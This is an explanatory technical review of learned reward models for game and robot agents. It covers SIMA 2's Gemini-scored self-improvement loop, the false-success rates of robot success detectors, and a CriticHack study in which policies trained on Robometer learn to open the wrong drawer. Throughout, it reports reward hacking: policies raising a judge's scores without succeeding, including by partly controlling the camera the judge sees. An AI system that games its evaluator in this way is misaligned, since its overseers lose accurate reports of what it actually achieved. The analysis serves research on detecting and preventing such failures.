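The agent is a fine-tuned Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and faster models. It receives images of the game and an instruction, and writes text that a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. It learned mainly from recordings of people playing. The team then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program could verify success. *Player-1* (2026), a later paper on game-playing agents, describes this stage as learning from verifiable rewards. In the self-improvement experiments, a model's score replaces the verification program.

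Without fine-tuning, Gemini can hardly play. *SIMA 2* reports that the original Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the tasks in the training environments and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. The loop therefore relies on the assumption that Leike and colleagues made about human users, that judging an outcome is easier than producing it.

One round of self-improvement works like this:

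1. The task setter, a prompted Gemini model, writes an instruction that the agent can probably carry out from its current situation.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. The reward model, also a prompted Gemini model, receives a video of the attempt and returns a score from 0 to 100.
4. The agent trains on the scored attempts, and the new version goes back to step 1.

The team can have the agent practise its weak skills more by rewriting the task setter's prompt or adding the agent's latest results to it. The task setter can also track the agent's performance during an episode and favour tasks likely to produce learning progress, which Schmidhuber used as a curiosity reward.

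The main argument for this design is that nobody can write a reward for every task in an open-ended world. The team's programs for checking on-screen text work only for events that trigger a message in the game, and each task needs its own program. The task "Go near the raw food silo" probably triggers no message. Human raters can judge such tasks, but they cost more. A prompted model can at least try to score any instruction that fits into a sentence, which is why the SIMA Team calls it a "universal reward function".

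### Fitting the score to human preferences

The scoring prompt has a rubric for whether the agent completed the task and how directly it worked toward the goal. A score of 50 or more counts as a success. The team adjusted the prompt until the scores agreed with human preferences between pairs of rollouts from a small dataset.

A prompt has less capacity to overfit a small dataset than a network's weights do. But a general rubric can't enable Gemini to recognise unfamiliar objects. The team also says its human judgements cover gameplay it had already collected, so they probably don't cover the behaviour that later rounds of practice produce.

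Preference pairs also can't establish where the line between failure and success should be. Suppose two failed attempts score 40 and 45 and a successful one scores 65. If a change to the prompt raised each score by 10 points, to 50, 55 and 75, every pair would still be in the right order, but both failures would now count as successes. To place the threshold, the team would need judgements of whether individual attempts succeeded. It collected such judgements, but its description of how it calibrated the prompt mentions only pairs.

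The rubric rewards directness because an agent that picks up everything in sight will sometimes gather the berries by accident. Some of the team's programmatic tests serve a similar purpose by requiring a message to stay on the screen for several seconds or by limiting how many actions the agent may take after finishing.

Combining completion and directness into one score can make a failed attempt count as a success. If completion were worth 60 points and directness 40 (invented weights), an agent that walked straight to the wrong hut would get 40 for directness, and another 10 or 15 points of partial credit would make the attempt a success. Rewarding directness might also discourage the agent from exploring. The team found that in unfamiliar games its agents tended to fail because they explored poorly, while people more often ran out of time.

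### Practice in an unfamiliar game

The team tested the loop in three experiments, two of them in ASKA, a Viking survival game that it had kept out of the agent's earlier training.

| Experiment | Source of the practice tasks | How the team measured the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tasks in ASKA | A fixed list | Scores from the reward model that trained the agent |
| Game progression in ASKA | The Gemini task setter | Progress in the game, with a person giving instructions |
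| Generated worlds | A set of tasks in urban scenes | Scores from the reward model that trained the agent |

The fixed list included gathering berries, sleeping in the shelter, extinguishing a campfire and opening the menu of a workshop hut. At first the agent scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After repeated rounds of practice it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people who had played ASKA for several hours or more.

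Since the agent trained on these scores, their rise alone doesn't show that it got better at the tasks. The comparison with people doesn't show this either, because the players presumably just tried to do what they were told. Suppose a player completes all ten tasks but wanders a little and scores 75 on each. An agent that takes the direct route on nine tasks for 95 points each and fails the other for 10 points would average 86.5, which is higher than the player's score despite the agent's lower success rate.

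An average above 50 doesn't mean that the agent reliably completes a task either. Six attempts at 80 and four at 10 average 52.

*SIMA 2* also shows examples of new behaviour, such as finding a rain collector and putting out a campfire, so the agent clearly learned something. The team could have run a stronger test with the programs it had already written to check tasks in ASKA from on-screen text. It used them to compare the original SIMA 2 with its predecessor, but it reports no such result for the agent after self-improvement.

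The second ASKA experiment used the complete loop. The team prompted the task setter to focus on skills that advance the game, including gathering, crafting, using menus and building. The task setter also received the reward model's evaluations, so it could set more tasks for the agent's weak skills. For example, ASKA's crafting menu looks very different from the menus in the agent's earlier games, and the agent could not use it well until the task setter had focused on it.

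Afterwards, a person started a new game and gave the agent step-by-step instructions for working through ASKA's technology tree, the sequence of things a player has to gather and build before the first villager arrives. The agent got much further than it had before the practice and built a shelter within an hour.

This is better evidence, because the state of the game determines whether there is a shelter. An agent that had only learned to get high scores from Gemini would not have built one. However, the person could choose instructions that suited the agent, and the team doesn't say how many times it ran the test. The team also didn't compare the agent with one that practised equally long on tasks written by people, so we can't tell how much the task setter contributed.

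### Practice in generated worlds

For the third experiment, the team used Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates an interactive world from a text description or an image. Genie 3 generates each frame in response to the agent's keyboard and mouse input. The agent practised in urban scenes, for example by looking for a lollipop in a candy store. The team then tested it in natural scenes, where one task was to find a red mushroom. Most tasks were about navigation.

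Scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. The agent also beat its earlier version on most of the test tasks, so it had not just memorised the practice scenes. But it might have learned habits that the reward model overrates, which would have raised its test scores too. This risk is probably smaller than it would be for crafting, since a video usually shows whether the agent is standing in front of a red mushroom.

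A conventional game keeps a record of where every object is, even if researchers can't read it. A world like this has no such record, so the obvious ground-truth measure is a person's judgement of the video. Generated video may also be harder to score. *GE-Sim 2.0* (2026), which simulates robot manipulation as video, found that its learned judge was about 8 percentage points less accurate on generated rollouts than on real recordings. The paper considers this good enough for evaluating policies. Training on the scores requires a more accurate judge, because training makes any behaviour the judge overrates more common.

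Genie 3's worlds also limit what an agent can practise. Genie 3 keeps a scene consistent for only about a minute, according to TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds*, whereas the agent had up to an hour to build its shelter in ASKA. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* warns more generally that an agent trained with inaccurate physics may become good at solving problems that don't exist outside the simulation. The test in natural scenes doesn't rule this out, because Genie 3 generated those scenes too.

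### What remains of the designer's objective

When a model also chooses the tasks, scoring each attempt correctly isn't enough to direct the agent toward important skills. The reward model scores an attempt only against its instruction, so picking berries and building a shelter can both score 100, and nothing in the reward makes the shelter more important. In the ASKA experiment, that priority came only from the task setter's prompt, which specified skills that advance the game. With a less specific prompt, the agent might have become very good at minor tasks such as picking berries.

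A changing mix of tasks also makes the average score hard to interpret. For example, an agent might succeed at 80% of gathering tasks and 20% of crafting tasks. Its overall success rate is 50% if the task setter proposes equal numbers of each, but rises to 74% if nine tasks in ten are gathering, even though the agent has learned nothing. This is why the experiment with a fixed list of tasks was necessary.

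Information about what the designers want enters this loop through the two prompts and the human preference pairs. In the ASKA experiment, the evaluations fed back to the task setter came from the reward model, so they repeated that model's mistakes. Evaluations from people or from the game would have added to that information.

A formula from a robot study shows how these mistakes can spread. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, give each task a weight of

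w = max(ε, 1 − p)

where p is the recent success rate according to a vision-language model and ε is a small minimum. The program then picks among the currently possible tasks in proportion to their weights. If the robot really succeeds 40% of the time, the task should have a weight of 0.6. If the model sees success 90% of the time, the weight is only 0.1. The false successes then do damage twice, because they reinforce the wrong behaviour and also cut the practice that might have corrected it.

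The formula gives impossible tasks the highest weight, since the robot never succeeds at them. An agent could get stuck on such a task, much as a curiosity-driven agent gets stuck in front of a noisy television. Fang and colleagues avoid this by excluding tasks that the current scene doesn't allow, and the SIMA Team avoids it by asking for tasks that are likely to be achievable.

Using one model family for the task setter, the agent and the reward model makes shared mistakes more likely. If Gemini confuses a rain collector with some other container, the agent may walk to the wrong object and the reward model may score the attempt as a success. The task setter would then receive a false report that the agent has mastered the skill. The team chose ASKA, a recent game, partly because it would be new to both Gemini and the agent. Fine-tuning has changed the agent, so its mistakes need not match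 the reward model's, but the experiments did not measure how often they do.

The loop also does not fully pass the influence test. The agent can't change the prompts, and announcing "I found a campfire" should not raise its score, because the reward model rates the video. But the agent turns the game's camera with the mouse, so it partly controls what the video shows. The same outcome could get a different score from a different angle. Camera angle also mattered for the simulated hand that only appeared to be grasping an object.

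In its announcement of *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind wrote that the agent can improve "entirely independently of human-generated demonstrations and intervention". This fairly describes the agent's practice in ASKA, but people had already taught it to play other games, and human preferences had shaped the scoring prompt.

### Successors and related tests in 2026

Google DeepMind does not seem to have released a successor to SIMA 2. In November 2026, the SIMA entry on its website still led to that agent. But *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a new version of the company's world generator in October, with better physics and sound. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, the new version keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, and the company says such worlds could train agents like SIMA.

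The company has also tried a different approach to games, using general-purpose coding agents. Playtech's *Patru agenți AI au terminat Minecraft în 27 de ore* reports that four agents based on the company's Gemini 4 Argon model finished Minecraft in 27 hours by writing 2,783 programs to control their characters. Nobody had trained the agents for the game, and they needed no learned reward model to determine whether the final dragon was dead.

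No independent group appears to have repeated the ASKA experiments. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) adapted several recent self-improvement methods to a collection of games in which agents get no tasks, demonstrations or game-specific knowledge. None of the methods raised performance consistently across all the games. This is a reason not to assume that the SIMA 2 results, which come from one game and a set of generated scenes, would carry over to every game, though it doesn't contradict them.

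*GTAGym* (2026) turns missions from a commercial game into tasks and checks whether the agent completed them by reading the game engine's state. Researchers could use such an environment to train an agent on a model's scores and then count how many high-scoring attempts actually succeeded.

The robot study by Fang and colleagues is the closest thing to an independent test of the approach. A Franka arm practised eight tasks in reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer, so the end of one attempt could be the start of the next. GPT-5.6 Terra, a vision-language model from OpenAI, identified which tasks were possible and judged each attempt from one photograph taken before it and one after. A small network learned to correct the movements of a frozen policy, using these judgements as its reward.

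People then rated attempts that the robot did not train on. Averaged over five training runs, the success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%. By the end, the success rate during practice was 70.4% according to the vision-language model. If the robot had mainly learned to get false successes from the model, the model's figure would probably have been much higher than the human one. The two figures come from different attempts, though, so they don't rule out some false successes. Before the training, the model's labels had matched human labels on all 100 test cases, which is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

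In one six-hour run, a person had to rearrange the scene after 30 of the robot's 456 attempts, usually because an object had fallen into an awkward position. People also wrote the list of tasks and the rules for when each was possible. The study therefore supports letting a model choose among tasks and score the attempts, but it doesn't test whether a model can invent tasks worth learning.

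## How often robot reward models mistake failure for success

If a robot seldom succeeds, many of the attempts that even an accurate detector labels as successes can be failures. Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts and 10 succeed. A detector that accepts 95% of successes and 5% of failures will accept, on average, 9.5 successes and 4.5 failures. Of those 14 accepted attempts, 32% are failures.

If the robot succeeds with probability p, and the detector accepts a share c of the successes and a share f of the failures, the false share of the accepted attempts is

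f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + cp]

The same detector gives very different results as the robot improves:

| Robot's true success rate | True successes accepted, per 100 attempts | False successes accepted | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 4.95 | 84% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 4.5 | 32% |
| 50% | 47.5 | 2.5 | 5% |
| 90% | 85.5 | 0.5 | 0.6% |

Halving the share of failures mistaken for successes would lower the 32% to 19%, but halving the share of missed successes, from 5% to 2.5%, would barely change it.

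In a closed loop, the effect also depends on which failures the detector accepts. Suppose the next policy imitates the 14 accepted attempts, so that it succeeds 68% of the time and repeats the accepted failures 32% of the time. If the detector's errors are random, it accepts only 5% of those failures in the next round, and the false share of accepted attempts drops to about 2%. But if the 4.5 false successes all show the robot opening the wrong drawer, and the detector always accepts that mistake, then the unchanged detector now accepts all the robot's failures instead of 5% of them, and the false share is 33%.

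Randomly missing successes does less harm than rewarding failures, because the robot can produce more successes. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found a similar asymmetry in tests with simulated reward models in Montezuma's Revenge. False rewards for following instructions slowed learning more than giving no such rewards, which amounts to missing every success.

### From a video to a score

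A vision-language model usually receives the instruction and sampled frames of the video, and the prompt determines the kind of score it outputs. *Video understanding*, a Google guide for developers, includes two example prompts for Google's robotics model. With the first, the model outputs the time at which the robot completed the task, or "null" if it never did. With the second, it chooses which of five brackets, from 0–20% to 80–100%, describes the progress in the final frame.

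Reward models tend to answer "yes" too often when asked simple yes-or-no questions. A program can instead read the probability the model assigns to "yes" and set a stricter threshold for success. *VLAW* (2026) counted an attempt as a success only if this probability exceeded 0.8, which substantially reduced the false successes among 40 hand-labelled attempts. A higher threshold can also reject real successes.

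*TOPReward* (2026) uses such probabilities from a model with no reward-specific training. On 279 robot attempts, its largest version achieved an ROC-AUC of 0.965, meaning a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 96.5% of the time. The figure for Robometer's trained success output was 0.930. ROC-AUC measures only how well the scores rank successes above failures, so it doesn't show what score should count as a success.

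### Turning successes into failures

Most large robot datasets contain few failures, so Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, created failures from successes by reversing hindsight relabelling. They kept the video and changed the instruction to one the robot had not carried out. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot, or a partly successful attempt to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut videos off before the robot finished.

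Each example has a score from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). A 4 means the result misses one minor requirement. Language models wrote the new instructions, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini rejected examples whose score didn't fit the video. The team added RoboArena, a collection of real policy tests in which people had scored both successes and failures. They then fine-tuned the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3-VL on all 45,072 examples.

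The invented failures still show a competent robot, so the gripper rarely slips off the handle or knocks over the pot. Training the smaller model without the invented failures raised its average error on the whole test set from 0.845 to 1.450 points. On the RoboArena part, which contains real failures, the error hardly changed (0.806 with the invented failures and 0.797 without). The rest of the test set consists of demonstrations and failures made by the same method as the training examples. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that invented failures help a model recognise real ones.

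### What the RoboReward benchmark measured

The test set has 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot, each checked by a person. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models, mostly from 2025, on how far their scores were from the correct ones on average. These are some of the results:

| Model | Average error, all examples | Average error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
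| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

GPT-5 mini's second place may be flattering. It had helped to select the examples, and the people who checked them could see its reasoning.

Average error also depends only on the size of the mistakes, not on whether they make a failure look like a success. Suppose again that 10 of 100 attempts deserve a 5 and the other 90 deserve a 1. A model that scores the successes correctly but gives every failure a 2 has an average error of 0.9, but still scores every success above every failure. A model that is perfect except for giving ten failures a 5 has an average error of only 0.4, although half the attempts it gives a 5 are failures.

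Lee and colleagues found that lower reward-model error correlated with better policies in simulation, with a coefficient of 0.83. They then trained a physical arm on two tasks, using end-of-episode rewards from a person, RoboReward 8B or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for robotics. When the task was to put a toy monkey on a towel, the arm's success rate rose from 5% to 75% with human rewards, 50% with RoboReward and 10% with the Gemini model. When the task was to open a drawer, it rose from 10% to 90% with human rewards, 80% with RoboReward and 45% with the Gemini model. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the Gemini model's poor result with the monkey is hard to attribute to chance.

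Some of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5's errors were large. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper fell to one side of the handle and the drawer stayed closed. When Lee and colleagues asked the model to describe that video, it wrote that the fingers had closed around the handle and the arm had pulled the box. It also gave 5 out of 5 while a monkey was still hovering above a towel, and only 2 out of 5 when the robot had opened the drawer. The model recognised the objects and the likely plan but apparently guessed the outcome.

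### The figures for Gemini Robotics ER 2

Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2 in July 2026, after an intermediate version, 1.6. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists success detection among the model's intended uses. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the model picks the correct one of five progress brackets 57.4% of the time. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The model finds the moment of a key event, such as when a cup is full, with 91.3% accuracy, and is off by 0.96 seconds on average.

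The company used different tests from RoboReward's, so these figures can't show how much the model has improved since version 1.5, and they don't include a false-success rate. Hansen and Xu also report that ER 2 has the highest accuracy at success detection among the models they compared. For a robot that succeeds 10% of the time, a detector that always answered "failure" would be 90% accurate. A team that wants to train on ER 2's judgements also needs to know how many failures it labels as successes.

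### Learning from comparisons between attempts

In a failed attempt, a robot may come close to the goal, drop the object and start again, so labelling the progress in each frame is difficult and expensive. It is much easier to tell that a successful attempt is better than a failed one. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) uses such comparisons to train on failed attempts that have no progress labels.

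Their model, based on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, estimates progress at each frame and whether the robot has completed the task. Given two videos, it also predicts which one follows the instruction better. For a successful demonstration, the progress target rises steadily to 1 at the end. The model learns from comparisons much as in the 2017 work on human preferences, but a program, not a person, labels each pair.

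The worse video in a pair can come from:

- a real attempt that failed or made less progress,
- a robot carrying out a different instruction, for which the progress target is zero,
- a successful video with part of it played backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work.

Robometer's training data include more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, plus videos of people. Liang and colleagues tested the model on 976 new recordings, using Kendall's τ to measure how well it ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of all pairs. Robometer scored 0.64, which means it put 82% of pairs in the right order if there were no ties. The two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47, although their five-point scale produces more ties, which lower the score.

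When trained only to estimate progress, the model scored 0.31 on ranking failures. Adding comparisons without real failures raised the score to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64. Another common measure is the correlation between predicted progress and time in successful videos. This was 0.93, 0.95 and 0.94 for the same three versions, so it gave almost no indication of how well they ranked failures.

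On a physical robot, 10,000 steps of practice with Robometer raised the success rate on one task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Robometer's training on mismatched instructions should help it avoid this error. But most of those instructions probably describe a task quite different from the one shown, rather than a similar one such as opening another drawer in the same cabinet. Luo and colleagues found that a robot trained on a learned reward can still learn to open the wrong drawer.

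### Perceived and true success

These rankings come from recordings that the policy could not adapt to. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) trained agents on a vision-language model's scores and found no reward hacking within its training budget. The agents' true reward rose with the model's reward, though a gap remained. Later experiments with robots had less reassuring results.

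*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared perceived success with true success on 40 tasks, six of them on a physical robot. Each policy began with random movements and no demonstrations, and its only reward came from a model that predicted progress from video. Perceived success is the highest progress the model predicts during an attempt, averaged over attempts, and true success is the same average for the highest true reward. If perceived success is high and true success is low, the policy is reward hacking. If both are low, the paper calls the failure "signal-limited", meaning that the reward was too weak or noisy for the policy to learn the task.

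When GPT-5 or the Gemini models supplied the rewards, failures were mainly reward hacking. Policies reached at least 50% success on only 7 tasks with GPT-5's rewards and 5 with Gemini's, compared with 24 for the team's own model, SOLE-R1. Most of SOLE-R1's failures were signal-limited. Robometer and RoboReward had almost no success outside one set of simulated tasks, even though both had been used to improve policies that already worked some of the time. A robot that starts with random movements presumably spends much longer in situations unlike anything in these models' training data.

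SOLE-R1 receives the first frame, several recent frames and its previous progress estimate. It writes a short explanation of what has changed, then gives a progress score from −100 to 100. To create training examples of failure, the team inserted random actions into simulated demonstrations and sometimes let the robot recover afterwards. Real demonstrations can't be rerun with different actions, so the team reversed parts of those videos instead. The resulting data contain 1.2 million explanations from about 41,000 videos.

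The team also reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and sorted the failures by their main cause, so the percentages here are shares of failures rather than rates of false success. The model detected a success that had not happened in 9% of failures with SOLE-R1, compared with 42% for GPT-5, 38% for Gemini 3 Pro and 35% for Gemini Robotics-ER. Sometimes the gripper was only blocking the view of the object, and the model interpreted this as the robot lifting it. Missing a brief event, such as the first contact with a handle, was the main cause of 34% of failures with SOLE-R1, compared with 14–19% for the others.

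When Schroeder and colleagues trained a version without the random-action failures, reward hacking increased substantially, even though the reversed videos remained. Without the written explanations, the reward became flatter and more failures were signal-limited. The first result fits Robometer's, where real failures also improved the ranking beyond what reversed videos and mismatched instructions had achieved.

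The reward may have made hacking easier because it is proportional at each step to the current progress estimate, not to the change since the last step. A robot can therefore collect reward at every step by hovering in a position that the model wrongly scores as 60% complete. Under the progress reward of Ghasemipour and colleagues, the robot would receive reward only once, for reaching that position. The team tried potential-based shaping and decided that the simpler reward was sufficient, but shaping would probably help more with a model that often overestimates progress.

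Signal-limited failures waste robot time, but the low reward makes them easier to notice than reward hacking.

### Prompts that accept fewer failures

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* describes a case of reward hacking. A simulated robot had to fit a nut onto a peg, and a frozen Qwen3-VL model judged its attempts. The predicted reward rose during training in five runs, but the robot never completed the task. The model often labeled the task complete too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the nut.

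The paper's remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction before training begins and leaves the model's weights alone. It cuts a few successful demonstrations into clips that start at the beginning and end at every possible moment. Only clips that reach the completed task count as successes. A second model sees examples of wrong judgements and proposes a new instruction, which the program keeps if it improves

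(share of failures rejected) + 0.01 × (share of successes accepted)

Because the weight is small, false successes lower the score far more than missed ones. An instruction that accepts every success but also 2% of failures scores 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99, while one that rejects everything scores 1.00. The search can therefore get stuck on an instruction that never gives any reward, so the team ran the search ten times for each task and kept the best result.

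In a task where the robot moves a can, the reward model accepted all the successful clips and 26.1% of the unsuccessful ones with the original instruction. With the new instruction, it accepted 68.8% of the successful clips and none of the unsuccessful ones. At these rates, if 10 of 100 attempts succeeded, the model would accept about 33 attempts with the original instruction, 70% of them failures, and about 7 with the new one, all of them successes.

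Policies trained with the new instructions succeeded more often, by up to 40% in one set of simulated tasks. When a physical robot learned to put a lid on a pot, its success rate was 20% higher after about 100 episodes and matched that of a robot trained with a hand-written success test.

Some of the new instructions described the scene incorrectly. One called a blue stick red, apparently because the model misperceived its color that way. Such wording might stop working if the lighting or camera changed. The false-success rate of zero also comes from the same three demonstrations that the program used to choose the instruction. Every failure among those clips shows a successful attempt before it is finished, so the search never tested the instructions on a robot that had completed the wrong task.

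### Failures that are hard to see

In each of these studies, the team's own method outperformed its competitors. The methods' ranking also depends on the test. In its own evaluation, TOPReward was slightly better than Robometer at detecting success, but when Liang and colleagues tested a version of it on their recordings, its τ was only 0.13.

*FailBench* (2026) compares failure detectors on 2,197 attempts from fourteen public sources, twelve of them with real robots. Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. Five of these specialised models could be compared directly with the models they started from, and all five did worse. This is a reason to doubt that specialised training automatically carries over to new robots, although detecting failures differs somewhat from scoring progress.

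Detectors were reliable when the outcome was clear from which object had moved, but close to chance when success depended on physical contact. On contact-heavy assembly tasks, no model's balanced accuracy exceeded 0.60. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, so guessing scores 0.50. A detector that got 60% of each right would accept 6 successes and 36 failures from the 100 attempts in the opening example.

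Other sensors can help with some of these cases. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) looked for failures among simulated attempts that the robot had already marked as successful. Measurements from the robot's joints revealed nearly all the failures when the task was to transfer an object, but only some when it was to insert one. The detector needed camera images to catch the rest reliably.

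## CriticHack: a robot learns to open the wrong drawer

A team that trains a robot on a learned reward usually checks whether the reward model scores successes above failures and whether the robot's success rate rises during training. *CriticHack*, a preprint from October 2026, describes training runs that passed both checks while the robot learned to open the wrong drawer more often. Luo and colleagues explain this with a formula, which they also used to predict when it would happen, based on a robot's attempts before training.

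### Two tasks and a control

In the main task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. If the arm fails to open the middle drawer but opens the upper one more than 20 mm further, the attempt counts as a "wrong-object failure". In the second task, the arm has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that is either blue or almost the same red. Stacking the decoy instead counts as a wrong-object failure.

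The robot uses a diffusion policy, a network that refines random noise in several steps into a short sequence of movements. The policy first learned from demonstrations. Luo and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning for 40 rounds of 126 attempts, with one reward at the end of each attempt. In some runs the reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success, and in others it was RoboReward-8B's score from 1 to 5, rescaled from 0 to 1. Both reward models were frozen.

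The control runs used the same starting policy, training method and number of attempts, but took their reward from the simulator. This reward increased with how far open the middle drawer was at the end of an attempt, reaching its maximum at 54 mm. The team then ran each trained policy for 512 test attempts and determined the outcomes from the simulator's state.

### Success and wrong-object failures rose together

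Before this training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures | All attempts that opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
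| Simulator's completion signal (control) | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

The small rise in wrong-object failures in the control runs is within the margin of error. These failures rose by at least 9.2 points in each of the five Robometer runs and by no more than 4.1 points in any control run, so a few unlucky runs do not explain the difference. Luo and colleagues then did three more runs with each reward and got the same pattern.

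The success rate understates the damage, because an attempt that opens both drawers counts as a success. Across all eight Robometer runs, such attempts made up about half of the extra successes (5.1 points out of 10), compared with about a quarter in the control runs (3.7 out of 14.5).

Robometer's published recipe penalizes the robot for every step, rewards predicted progress, and ends the attempt once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of 4,464 simulated drawer attempts, this threshold would have ended 89% of the wrong-object failures but only 73% of the successes. It would have ended the failures at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for the successes. Opening the wrong drawer could therefore reduce the robot's total step penalty.

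The effect was smaller from a second starting policy, which had already trained on both reward models. Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8, while a control reward for opening the middle drawer raised success by 13.3 and barely changed wrong-object failures. Comparing each test attempt before and after the five Robometer runs shows that the robot mostly went from fumbling to opening a drawer, but often the wrong one. Among attempts that had failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

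### The same policies on a physical arm

Luo and colleagues also ran the policies from the first starting point on a Franka arm, without further training. The cabinet matched the simulated one in size and position. The team did 120 trials with the starting policy and 120 for each reward, split equally among three training runs.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
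| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

After training on Robometer, the arm had 29 wrong-object failures and 21 successes. The two trained groups' rates of wrong-object failure differed by 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. Their success rates were too close to tell apart with this many trials. A team that tracked only the success rate would have concluded that Robometer improved the robot about as much as the correct reward did.

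### Why Robometer looked accurate

On the starting policy's 512 simulated attempts, Robometer scored successes above failures 85% of the time (a ROC-AUC of 0.850). It scored successes above wrong-object failures only 54% of the time (0.539), barely better than chance.

The overall figure is an average of the figures for the two kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are. Of the 424 failures, 72 (17%) were wrong-object failures. The other 352 were mostly attempts that achieved little, and Robometer's ROC-AUC against these was 0.914:

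0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

The average is therefore a very poor measure of how Robometer handles the wrong drawer. It would still have been about 0.76 if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, and only about 0.93 if it had scored them all below every success.

To test whether Robometer's scores distinguished between the drawers, Luo and colleagues used it to rescore 3,584 recorded attempts with different instructions. With the instruction "pick up the cup", nearly all the scores fell to almost zero, so the scores do depend on the type of task. But with "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top one averaged 0.60. RoboReward-8B also scored the wrong drawer higher, but by a smaller margin.

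Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" would not fix the reward. The difference is 0.68 − 0.75 = −0.07 for successes and 0.62 − 0.60 = 0.02 for wrong-object failures, so the corrected reward would favour the wrong drawer.

Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on examples of the same action applied to another object in the scene. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue more broadly, in *Position*, that developers should collect many more recordings of robots behaving badly. They found that all three robot reward models they analysed tended to reward unsafe behaviour, poor execution and shortcuts that only seem to complete the task.

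### The exponential reweighting rule

A ROC-AUC near 0.5 means that Robometer hardly distinguished the two drawers. It doesn't explain why the robot opened the wrong one more often than before. For that, Luo and colleagues use a standard result about training that seeks reward but penalises changes to the policy. Let π₀(τ) be the probability of a rollout τ under the starting policy and π(τ) its probability under the new one. KL-regularised optimisation maximises

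E[r(τ)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over the new policy's rollouts and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The larger β is, the more it costs to move away from the starting policy.

The solution multiplies each rollout's probability by exp(reward/β):

π\*(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

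r(τ) = β ln[π\*(τ)/π₀(τ)] + β ln Z

Substituting this into the objective cancels the terms with π₀ and leaves

β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on the new policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only if π equals π\*, so π\* gives the highest value. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) derives the rule for language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof for whole rollouts.

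Robometer's mean reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 over all attempts, which implies a mean of about 0.18 for the other failures. To illustrate the rule with these drawer figures, we can assume that every rollout of a given kind receives the mean reward for that kind and that β is 1.

| Outcome | Share before | Reward r | exp(r) | Share × exp(r) | Share after |
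|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 1.90 | 0.33 | 23% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 1.84 | 0.26 | 18% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.82 | 58% |

Each entry in the last column is the entry before it divided by that column's total, 1.41. Success and wrong-object failure both become more common, while the other failures become less common. With a true reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else, success would rise to about 36% and wrong-object failure would fall to about 11%.

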